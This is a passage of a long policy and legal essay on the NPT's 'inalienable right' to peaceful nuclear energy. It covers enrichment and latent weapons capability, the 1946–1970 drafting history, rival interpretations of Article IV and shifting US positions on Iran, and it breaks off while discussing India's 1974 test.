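# The right to peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, latent weapons capability, and the case of civilian AI

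## The treaty's bargain and the short distance from reactor fuel to weapons material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on who may have nuclear weapons. It dates from 1968, took effect in 1970 and has about 190 parties. It limits lawful possession to the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state and has promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

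The treaty also affirms that all parties have an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. But a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the material for a bomb, so a state can get much closer to a weapon without breaking its treaty commitments. Drafters of an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) will face a similar problem, because a guaranteed right to civilian AI would cover systems that may also have military uses.

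### What the parties promised each other

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has only eleven articles. In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or acquire them, or seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices" because, according to *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, a guide from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a device for civil engineering would use the same technology as a bomb.

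Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also bars every party from exporting nuclear material, or specialised equipment for producing it, to those states for peaceful use unless safeguards apply. The safeguards must comply with Article IV and avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development.

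Under paragraph 1 of Article IV, nobody may read the treaty as limiting the "inalienable right" of its parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful ends. They hold this right "without discrimination", but only "in conformity with Articles I and II", so it does not protect work on a weapon. In paragraph 2, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Those in a position to do so also promise to help others develop nuclear energy, with regard for the needs of developing countries. NTI notes that many non-nuclear-weapon states had asked for the article.

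Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The departing state makes that judgment itself, and no clause requires it to give up what it built as a member. Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

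Diplomats sort these promises into three "pillars": non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament. *Nuclear Weapons 2*, a teaching unit by Herrera and Credi last revised in December 2025, traces the exchange to an earlier United Nations resolution that called for an acceptable balance of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons. The treaty's balance is lopsided in form, because the ban on acquiring weapons is specific and applies at once, while the promises of help and disarmament are open-ended.

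The treaty does not draw a clear line between civilian and military nuclear work. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear explosive devices, but the treaty never mentions enrichment or reprocessing, and it sets no level or quantity at which nuclear material ceases to be peaceful. Article III allows trade in equipment for producing fissile material, under safeguards. States have long disagreed over whether Article IV protects every plant that produces such material. The disagreement matters because the same technology can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material.

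### Two routes to the same material

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most of today's power reactors run best at around 5 percent and some advanced designs at nearly 20 percent, while weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent. An enrichment plant repeatedly removes small amounts of uranium-238, and uranium for a reactor differs from uranium for a bomb only in how far this process has gone.

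The other route to weapons material is plutonium. In his May 2026 explainer *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren writes that uranium-238 in a working reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, some of which remains in the used fuel. Reprocessing separates that plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or a weapon. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to hide.

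The sensitive parts of a nuclear program are therefore enrichment and reprocessing, rather than the reactor itself. A state that buys its fuel abroad and sends the used fuel back has electricity, experience and trained people, but it has no means of its own to produce weapons material unless it also has an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

### What inspectors count

Ordinary safeguards resemble an audit. The state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors check the state's records by counting items, taking samples for analysis, attaching seals and reviewing surveillance recordings. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines diversion as the removal of material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". A state that cannot account for its plutonium therefore has a safeguards problem even if nobody can show where the plutonium went.

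The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which nobody can rule out a nuclear explosive. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 percent or more), or 8 kilograms of plutonium of almost any grade, including what ordinary power reactors produce. These amounts allow for processing losses, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that sustain a chain reaction.

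These figures are less firm than they look. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that advisers to the agency proposed numerical detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) reports that some experts think a moderately skilled state could build a weapon with less uranium than analysts usually assume.

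Inspectors need to detect a diversion before the state can build a bomb, so the IAEA plans its visits around how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal components. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds of them, one to three months for material still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched or natural uranium. The IAEA cautiously assumes that the state has already built its workshops and tested every other part of the weapon.

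How much warning inspectors can give therefore depends on what the state may lawfully hold. Competent inspection gives months of warning if a country keeps only low enriched uranium, but weeks at best if it keeps separated plutonium, even lawfully and under seal.

Inspectors can report a diversion but have no power to stop it. The hope is that fear of early discovery will deter states from trying, an effect the IAEA calls "essentially non-quantifiable". Ordinary safeguards also depend heavily on what the state has declared. This weakness led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which widens inspectors' access. The rules also permit some uses that are not peaceful. After making an arrangement with the agency, a state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion.

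### How much of the work reactor fuel represents

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes as the effort needed to reach a given level of enrichment. The separative work per kilogram depends on the concentration of uranium-235 in the starting uranium, the product, and the depleted leftovers (called tails), but not on the type of machine.

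Suppose an operator sets out to enrich natural uranium to 90 percent, with 0.3 percent tails, and pauses at 4.5 percent, a normal level for power-reactor fuel. The share of the work already done is the effort spent on all the 4.5 percent uranium needed for one kilogram of the final product, divided by the total effort of making that kilogram from natural uranium.

The answer is about 69 percent if the final stage strips its leftovers to 0.3 percent uranium-235, and about 76 percent if it stops at the natural concentration and returns the leftovers to the start as feed. "About three quarters" is a fair round figure, though a little high for the first case. The same calculation gives the figures for the other enrichment levels.

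| Share of uranium-235 | Where it occurs | Effort towards 90 percent uranium already spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium | None |
| 4.5 percent | Fuel for most power reactors | 69 to 76 percent |
| 20 percent | Threshold of highly enriched uranium | About 90 percent |
| 60 percent | The highest level Iran has stockpiled | About 98 percent |

Published figures agree that most of the effort of enriching uranium to weapons grade is spent reaching the lower enrichment levels. Holdren finds that reaching 5 percent enrichment takes 71 percent of the effort needed to reach 93 percent, and reaching 60 percent takes 97 percent of it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the share at about 90 percent for uranium enriched to 20 percent. Lincy and Milhollin give "over 90%" for uranium at 60 percent, which is correct but somewhat understates the share.

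Most of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 is done by the time it reaches 4.5 percent, even though 4.5 is much closer to zero than to 90. A graphic in the Washington Institute's *The Uranium Enrichment Process* (2023) shows why. It starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 atoms of uranium-238 brings the mixture to 5 percent uranium-235. Removing another 105 brings it to 20 percent, 23 more to nearly 60 percent, and a final 4 to almost 90 percent. The graphic is a simplification, because a real plant loses some uranium-235 in the tails and separative work is not a count of atoms.

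The percentages describe the work of enriching a kilogram of uranium, so they do not mean that a government with a small stock of reactor fuel is three quarters of the way to a bomb. It may have far too little uranium, and if it bought the fuel abroad, it may have no plant to enrich it further. A state is much closer to weapons material when it has a large stock and its own enrichment plant, as a self-sufficient civilian fuel programme would.

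### Breakout time, latent capability and hedging

Analysts can use the size of a state's stock of nuclear material and the capacity of its enrichment plant to estimate its breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it had decided to. Lincy and Milhollin describe their estimate for Iran as a theoretical minimum. It assumes that the known centrifuges run continuously at their proven or estimated capacity, and they expect the real time to be longer.

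At the end of breakout, the state has the material for a weapon but not yet a weapon. The enriched uranium leaves the plant as a gaseous compound. The state must then turn it into metal, shape the metal, and have all the other parts ready and working together. Respectable estimates of this stage for Iran run from a month to a year, according to Holdren.

But the two jobs can overlap. Lincy and Milhollin point out that the non-nuclear parts need only laboratory-scale work, which outsiders would struggle to detect. If a state has secretly finished that work, breakout time is most of the time it still needs to build a weapon. Otherwise, breakout time leaves out the longer part of the project. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the work is finished, so they measure the uranium, which they can see.

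Breakout time matters only if a government makes the political decision to seek a weapon, and NTI's tutorial *Nuclear 101* expresses doubt that states base real policy on such calculations. Lincy and Milhollin wrote in June 2025 that no country had ever diverted inspected material and rushed to build a bomb. They attribute this to the risk of discovery, isolation and attack, and they worry more about secret plants. The declared stock still poses a risk, because a secret plant that starts from diverted enriched uranium can be smaller and can finish in days or weeks instead of months.

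A state has a latent capability if it has the material, plants and skills to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not built one. The term (also "nuclear latency") refers only to what the state could do, whatever its intentions. A government is hedging when it deliberately keeps this capability to preserve the option of building a weapon.

To tell hedging from ordinary energy policy, analysts look for more enrichment than the country's reactors could use, stocks without a civilian purpose, military involvement and poor cooperation with inspectors, but none of these proves what the government intends. Iran, for example, built its own enrichment plants even though Russia supplied the fuel for its one power reactor. Holdren lists a weapons option, insurance against a Russian cutoff and fuel for future reactors as possible motives, and thinks a mixture is most likely. The same plant serves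 all of these motives, and the government need not choose among them until much later.

### What a right adds to a capability

A state's nuclear capability consists of its plants, stocks of material and engineers. The right in Article IV is treaty text, which could add to that capability permission, a claim to assistance, or legitimacy. People who argue about the article go wrong when they treat these three as the same thing.

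Paragraph 1 of Article IV permits peaceful nuclear work, but it adds less than its language suggests, because a state that had signed no treaty would not need permission to enrich uranium. The paragraph stops other parties from reading the ban in Article II so broadly that it rules out peaceful work. It does not itself give a state any nuclear capability, but it lets the state work openly, where it can recruit, train and buy more easily than it could in secret.

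Paragraph 2 gives states a claim to assistance, which can change what they are physically able to do. A country without a nuclear industry may need foreign reactors, equipment and training to have a programme at all. But "fullest possible" specifies no technology or amount, so a supplier that would rather not sell an enrichment plant can use the wording to justify refusing.

A government that enriches uranium in the name of Article IV can seek legitimacy abroad by describing its programme as the exercise of a right and objections to it as discrimination. Iran Daily's *International agreements as ...* makes this argument when it contrasts the "inalienable right" with decades of suspicion towards the peaceful programmes of non-nuclear states. One article from a newspaper in an interested country is an example of the argument, but it isn't evidence that the argument persuades. The argument may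 not have to persuade many people if it makes sanctions harder to agree on while the plant keeps running.

A state can have any of these without the others. Suppliers may refuse to sell to a country whose right to enrich they accept in principle. A state that inspectors catch hiding material loses legitimacy but keeps every machine it gained through foreign help. A rich country with good engineers might have built the same plants without Article IV, in which case the right changed only how other governments could respond. The question for each state that came close to a weapon through civilian work is therefore how much of its capability it would have had anyway.

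## 1946–1970: how the right was written, and the dispute over what it covers

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, the first American plan for controlling atomic energy, did not allow for a national right to enrich uranium. In January 1946, five months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose a policy. A panel of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, did most of the work. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential scientist. The government published the report in March.

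### Ownership or inspection

The consultants considered roughly today's arrangement, in which governments own their nuclear plants, promise not to build bombs and let inspectors in. They expected it to fail. According to *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel* (Sokolski and Squassoni, 2025), the consultants reasoned that enrichment and plutonium recycling were so central to bomb-making that inspectors could monitor the plants and still not catch a diversion in time to stop a bomb. They thought inspection might even be worse than useless, because it would draw attention to dangerous work while letting governments continue it.

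The consultants therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines, and own and run every plant that made weapons-usable material in quantity. Governments and companies would keep the safer work, such as small research reactors and medical isotopes, under licence. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its territory would alarm other countries while they still had plants on their own territory.

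This had a big practical advantage over inspection. A national enrichment plant would break the rules by existing, so nobody would have to work out what the government wanted it for. Under the NPT, the same plant can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose, which is much harder to establish than its existence.

The consultants mistakenly hoped that operators could "denature" plutonium, meaning spoil it for weapons by mixing in other isotopes, and so counted too many reactors as safe. The IAEA now applies its 8-kilogram threshold to plutonium of almost any grade.

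President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and it wanted to keep its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

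By December 1953 the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had both tested bombs, and an international monopoly of dangerous plants was no longer realistic. President Eisenhower then proposed "Atoms for Peace" to the UN General Assembly. Governments would contribute uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would store it and distribute it for power, medicine and agriculture. The agency was founded in 1957 as the IAEA. It helped governments build their own programmes and inspected how they used its help, but it never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described.

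The 1946 panel had rejected this arrangement, and nobody had really answered its objection. According to Sokolski and Squassoni, the US Atomic Energy Commission was instead counting on America to monopolise the world market for enriched uranium and keep the methods secret. If nobody else could make fuel, it would hardly matter whether inspectors could safeguard fuel-making. But reprocessing and centrifuge technology began to spread in the 1950s, and by the 1970s the monopoly was gone.

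### What the drafters refused to write down

Diplomats negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, mostly at an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and many governments expected more countries to follow. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee and wrote the drafts. Norman Wulf, who led US policy on the treaty from 1998 to 2002, writes in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, a book review for the Arms Control Association, that the nuclear-weapon states' early drafts dealt only with non-proliferation, and that Articles IV and VI were added once states without the weapons joined the bargaining.

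Some delegations wanted the treaty to stop states well before they could build a bomb. Alva Myrdal of Sweden compared the path to a weapon to a ladder with many rungs and asked at which rung the treaty should stop states, since a ban on the final act of manufacture would come late. Sokolski and Squassoni report that diplomats from Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries argued against allowing states to make nuclear fuel at all, because it was the kind of dangerous activity the treaty was meant to prevent. Other negotiators assured them that the subject would come up later, but it never did.

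In 1967, Mexico proposed that states with nuclear technology should have a duty to contribute to its development in other countries. Several countries went further, according to *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026). They wanted the treaty to include an explicit right to fuel-cycle technology and to oblige suppliers to provide reactor fuel. The committee did not adopt their amendments. It kept a weaker form of Mexico's proposal, and the final text has capable parties "co-operate in contributing" instead of giving them a duty to contribute.

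Mark Goodman, who retired from the US State Department in 2025 after thirty years of work on these questions, thinks the vagueness was deliberate. American negotiators told the others that the promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" would not override national laws, patents or export controls, or compel anybody to sell. They also said the treaty did not prohibit enriching uranium or stockpiling the product, as long as both were under safeguards.

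Both sides of today's debate tend to quote only half of this record. Sokolski and Squassoni are right that the attempt to name the whole fuel cycle failed, but the attempt to forbid fuel-making failed too, so the record establishes neither a guarantee of enrichment nor a ban on it. It does rule out a duty to supply fairly firmly, because states asked for that duty explicitly, did not get it, and heard from one of the two principal drafters that the remaining words did not contain it.

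The standard rule of interpretation, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, gives priority to the ordinary meaning of the text, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and treats drafting history as a supplement. Goodman argues that American statements carry special authority because the United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted the text and decided together how to answer amendments. That is a good reason to take the statements seriously, but it does not quite make them binding on the treaty's roughly 190 parties, most of which did not take part in the drafting.

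### Foster's test for "manufacture"

Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to "manufacture" nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not define the word or say whether manufacture begins with the first enriched uranium, the first bomb component, or the finished bomb. The usual answer comes from William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who testified to the Senate in July 1968, just after the treaty opened for signature. The physicist James Acton sets out Foster's testimony at length in *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), drawing on Mohamed Shaker's history of the negotiations.

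Under Foster's test, now known as the Foster criteria, facts indicating that the purpose of an activity was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". Foster said that building an experimental prototype of such a device would count as manufacture, as would producing components relevant only to such a device. A state can therefore break Article II before it has a working bomb.

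Foster added that placing an activity under safeguards would help to allay suspicion but would not by itself settle whether the activity complied with the treaty. On his test, a state could enrich uranium under IAEA inspection and still be in breach if other facts showed that the uranium was for a weapon. Governments often argue, however, as though the presence of inspectors settled compliance.

People quote the next part of the testimony less often, and Acton had not seen it until he obtained Shaker's book. Foster listed activities that the United States would not consider violations "per se". The list included uranium enrichment and stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme, as long as both were under safeguards. It also included plutonium-fuelled power reactors, fast breeder reactors (which can produce more plutonium than they consume) and research on the properties of metallic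 plutonium.

The last item is remarkable because the IAEA thinks a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in perhaps a week or so. The American official in charge of explaining the treaty told the Senate that a non-nuclear-weapon state could lawfully do research on this material.

Acton concludes that Foster thought Article IV permitted nearly anything short of building a weapon, given safeguards and peaceful intent. He also concedes that one paragraph of Senate testimony "hardly settles" the law, and that outsiders cannot determine peaceful intent in practice. The second concession is more damaging because the test, though it works well for a warhead casing, works badly for a centrifuge hall, where any evidence of purpose is in someone's files or thoughts. The 1946 panel had wanted to avoid this kind of inquiry.

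### The claim to the full fuel cycle

Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law whose book Wulf reviewed, makes the widest claim for Article IV in *Scope, Meaning and Juridical Implication of the NPT Article IV(1) Inalienable Right*, published by Arms Control Law in 2013. He starts from the *Lotus* principle, named after a 1927 judgment about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. Under this principle, states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. Joyner argues that no rule prohibits enrichment or reprocessing, so non-nuclear-weapon states may run the full fuel cycle if they make no explosive devices and conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

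Up to this point his conclusion matches Foster's list. The treaty text also supports it, since Article III regulates trade in equipment for producing fissile material, which would be very odd if the buyers could never lawfully use that equipment.

Joyner then goes much further, classing the right as one of the fundamental rights of states because more than 190 states have recognised it as inalienable. He thinks everyone else is obliged not to seriously prejudice such rights, and that this obligation is *jus cogens*, one of the small class of rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart even by agreement. If so, the Security Council acted unlawfully in 2006 when it ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and the order was void. A clause in the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those under other treaties, but Joyner replies that Iran was asserting a right,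 and that the clause does not cover conflicts between obligations and rights.

Iran's government makes a similar argument. At the treaty's 2026 Review Conference, which ended without agreement, Najafi (2026) said in *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi* that states have an "inherent right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle". Iran's UN mission added that the law sets no limit on the level of enrichment under IAEA supervision, according to *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Gokmen, 2026). The mission is correct that the treaty sets no limit, but Foster's test still applies to a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, because enriching far beyond any civilian need is evidence about a state's purpose.

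The second half of Joyner's argument is much weaker than the first. Wulf points out in a review for the Arms Control Association that the opening of Article IV is a savings clause, a common device for protecting existing rights from a treaty's new obligations. It governs how people read the NPT but does not stop the Security Council from acting under the UN Charter. Goodman notes that both the UN and the IAEA had their powers before the NPT.

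The claim that the right is *jus cogens* also conflicts with state practice. The United Arab Emirates has promised the United States that it will not enrich or reprocess, and hardly anybody thinks this promise is void. If a state can give up the freedom in a trade agreement, it does not look like a rule from which no agreement may depart. Najafi's request to the conference is also awkward for Iran. He asked it to reaffirm a right to peaceful energy "including" the full national fuel cycle, which the drafters had declined to put in the article.

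Article IV requires conformity with Articles I and II but does not mention Article III, which requires safeguards. Defenders of Iran therefore argue that its right is intact, because the IAEA found it in breach of its safeguards agreement but nobody ever formally found it in breach of Article II. The omission helps them less than they think, since Article III is binding whether or not Article IV mentions it. Wulf adds that if a state's breach prevents the agency from telling whether it is keeping its promises, one can reasonably call that a breach of the NPT itself.

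### The case against any right to make fuel

Henry Sokolski, who directs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, argues that if the treaty protects every activity with some conceivable civilian use, it protects a state's progress to the brink of a bomb, and it is hard to see why anyone should value it as a non-proliferation treaty. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had made a similar complaint in the 1970s. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, also makes a legal argument, which goes roughly as follows.

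The right exists only "in conformity with" Articles I and II. To conform to those articles, a state must also accept the safeguards of Article III, which exist to keep civilian material out of weapons. Inspectors cannot effectively safeguard some activities, including fuel-making, because the material is so close to a bomb that they would detect its diversion too late to stop a weapon being made. So the treaty does not protect fuel-making as "peaceful", whatever the owner's intentions.

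This argument is stronger than its critics usually allow. The wording of Article III supports it, since safeguards serve verification "with a view to preventing diversion". Sokolski also reports that the IAEA loses track of many bombs' worth of material every year at declared fuel-making plants. This can happen without any theft, because measurements are imprecise. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the flow to within one percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

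*‘Making nuclear fuel’ under the NPT*, a post on the personal blog Soldier of the Pen, replies in defense of the inspectors. It points out that the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement aims at timely detection, and at deterrence through the risk of detection, but does not promise prevention. The post also says that a state would need a year or more to build a deliverable weapon. It is right about the agreement, but it gives no figures to support its claim that knowledgeable people find the odds of detection adequate. The time needed to build a weapon is also little reassurance if the material leaves the plant in the first week and nobody knows where it is.

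Sokolski argues that because inspectors cannot give enough warning at some plants, the treaty does not protect those plants, but the second claim does not follow from the first. Article III obliges states to accept safeguards. It does not set a minimum warning time or withdraw protection from plants where the warning is short. The American negotiators and Foster named safeguarded enrichment as permissible. One can answer that they believed in 1968 that safeguards would work, and that the permission should lapse now that experience has shown otherwise. This is a reasonable argument for changing the rule, but it describes the existing rule only if the other parties agree, and by Sokolski's own account they do not. He lists Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Africa, Brazil, Iran and the United States among the governments that held the broad view in 2010.

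Sokolski has a precedent in Article V for changing a treaty by reinterpretation. The article promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for uses such as digging canals. These explosions turned out to cost more than conventional ones once the cleanup of fallout was counted, no state ever asked for the service, and governments came to regard any nuclear test as suspect. Article V lapsed without an amendment. A right to make fuel seems unlikely to lapse the same way while governments want fuel plants. Article V lapsed because no state was losing anything, whereas Iran, Japan and Brazil would lose a great deal without a right to make fuel.

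He also proposes protecting only real benefits, which would exclude money-losing activities such as reprocessing. Article IV does not mention profit, however, and governments fund many energy projects that lose money. His argument is stronger when he cites the final document of the 2000 Review Conference, which refers to conformity with Articles I, II and III together. But Wulf, who led the American delegation that year, regards such documents as political commitments without legal force.

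In the same volume, Robert Zarate counts three qualifications on the "inalienable right". Christopher Ford, a former official of the George W. Bush administration, relies more on the treaty's wording. He wrote for the New Paradigms Forum in 2009 that Article IV protects the research, production and use of "nuclear energy" and gives nobody a right to a particular technology. A state can have nuclear energy without an enrichment plant if it can buy fuel. Ford would judge each technology by its proliferation risk. Otherwise, he warned, Article IV would become the treaty's "suicide note", because every country could claim the right to stay just short of having a weapon.

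Ford's reading fits the text well enough, but it does not show that enrichment is forbidden. If Article IV does not guarantee enrichment, then enrichment has the same legal status as any other activity that no treaty authorizes, and states may do it under Joyner's *Lotus* principle. Forbidding it requires a prohibition, and neither Ford nor Sokolski and Squassoni can point to one that applies to all non-nuclear-weapon states. The Security Council can impose one on a particular state, as it did on Iran, and it would not have needed to if the treaty already contained one.

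### A permission without a claim

Goodman's view falls between these two and is easier to defend than either. On this view, the right to peaceful nuclear energy is a freedom that states already had as sovereigns. The treaty recognises that freedom rather than granting it, and leaves it subject to Articles I, II and III. The treaty generally permits enrichment and reprocessing if they are not for weapons, but it does not entitle any state to receive the technology from others.

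This fits the failed amendments on both sides, Foster, and how states have behaved since. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice counts where it shows that the parties agree on a meaning. Wulf observes that suppliers attached conditions to nuclear exports both before and after the NPT, and that the parties knew this when they made the treaty permanent in 1995. Non-nuclear-weapon states did this too. When Wulf was writing, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate guidelines for nuclear sales, had 41 non-nuclear-weapon states and five nuclear-weapon states.

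Developing countries often say that export controls have made the promise of "the fullest possible exchange" empty. Goodman finds little evidence for this. The IAEA's yearly spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 percent more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. Six countries had nuclear power in 1968, and 31 have it now. These figures show that a lot of cooperation took place, but not that a country which wanted an enrichment plant could buy one. On Goodman's own reading, such a country had no claim to one.

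The weak point in Goodman's account is the word "generally". He says that safeguarded activities are presumed to be peaceful, and that a state loses this presumption by diverting material or working in secret, as Iran did before 2003. The treaty has no procedure for deciding when a state has lost the presumption or how it can regain it. In practice, the IAEA's Board of Governors makes a finding, the Security Council may act, and governments then argue for years about whether the state has put things right.

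Goodman calls the debate over rights "both bitter and pointless", because statements of rights have no practical effect and only language that repeats the treaty can win consensus. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, is a good example. Its preamble, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), recalls the right in nearly the words of Article IV and does not mention enrichment there, so all sides could vote for it and keep their own interpretations.

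Still, "pointless" seems too strong. In 2025 an Iranian deputy foreign minister made recognition of his country's treaty rights a condition for renewing talks with Washington, as Sokolski and Squassoni report. Governments do not usually use their bargaining power to obtain words they consider worthless. If Washington accepts that enrichment is a right, Iran can ask for more in return for each restriction than it could if enrichment were merely something the treaty does not forbid.

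### How the American position moved

In 1968 the United States was trying to get other countries to sign the treaty, so it had reason to reassure them, as Foster's testimony did. Washington continued to treat fuel-making by friendly countries as acceptable. In the 1970s the Ford administration came close to letting the Shah of Iran reprocess American-origin fuel, and in the 1980s Washington let Japan and western European countries do so.

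The tone changed after the discovery of Iran's secret plants. In February 2004 President George W. Bush complained of a "loophole" through which states could "cynically manipulate" the treaty to acquire nearly everything they needed for a bomb. This was a political attack on the treaty's terms, but calling the problem a loophole conceded that it was legal. Bush asked states without fuel-making plants to renounce them in exchange for reliable supplies of fuel. Sokolski writes that Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Argentina and Iran were among those unwilling to give up what they considered their right.

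American officials contradicted one another about Iran's legal claim. Ford recalls that he and some colleagues publicly disputed it during Bush's first term. An Energy Department publication then endorsed Iran's interpretation, and in late 2007 the State Department sent Congress a clarification that, in Ford's view, explained very little. Under President Obama, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told Iran in July 2009 that it had no right to control the full enrichment and reprocessing cycle. That was true at the time, because Security Council resolutions required Iran to stop. Ford complained in his New Paradigms Forum essay that her statement left open whether Iran had the right before the resolutions, and whether every other country still had it.

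Secretary of State John Kerry was more direct in August 2015, while defending a deal that allowed Iran to keep enriching. "The NPT is silent on the right to enrich", he said, in remarks quoted by National Review's *There Is No International-Law ‘Right’ to Enrich Uranium*. His statement is compatible with Foster's, because Foster was explaining what the treaty does not forbid and Kerry what it does not guarantee. American officials had moved from reassuring states about their freedom to denying that this freedom amounted to a claim, and could do so without retracting the 1968 testimony.

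The second Trump administration hardened the demand. In May 2025 its envoy Steve Witkoff said that the United States could not allow Iran "even 1%" of an enrichment capability, because enrichment enables weaponisation, as S&P Global's *US, Iran spar over uranium enrichment* (2025) reported. This is close to the reasoning of 1946, which also focused on what a plant can do, but Witkoff applied it only to Iran. A month earlier, the US energy secretary had suggested that America might help Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium.

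The formal American case remained narrower than the demand. In the April 2026 *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, Yeaw (2026) accused Iran of a "flagrant violation of Article III" and of amassing uranium enriched to a level with no credible civilian justification, but did not argue that Article IV excludes enrichment. This argument is consistent with Foster's position because it relies on broken safeguards and on facts that indicate a purpose.

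The two sides often did not answer each other's arguments. In October 2026 Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, said that Iran had broken the rules. The Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov replied that the nuclear programme was Iran's "inalienable right", according to Mehr News Agency's *Russia dismisses US’s call for Iran to abandon nuke program*. His reply did not address whether Iran had broken the rules. On 1 December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that Iran should keep the right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under reliable international control, as reported in РИА Новости's *Генсек ООН заявил, что Иран должен сохранить право на обогащение урана* (2026). Acheson and Lilienthal's panel, however, had concluded that no control of a national enrichment plant could be reliable.

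## 1974–1980: India's test, supplier restrictions and the first warnings about latent capability

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had refused to sign the NPT, so the treaty's ban on explosive devices did not apply to it. But it had promised Canada and the United States that it would use their nuclear assistance for peaceful purposes, and it maintained that it had kept that promise.

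### A promise about purpose

In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, known as CIRUS. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. CIRUS started up in July 1960 and, according to the Nuclear Museum, produced most of the plutonium for the 1974 test. The safeguards were weak. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable from the day of the test, cited Canadian regulators' opinion that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

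Both suppliers had foreseen the problem. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows that the State Department warned India in October 1970 that nobody could distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapons test, and that a test would violate the spirit and terms of American assistance. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning. In February 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau predicted India's defence, that a device for "peaceful" purposes was consistent with the agreements.

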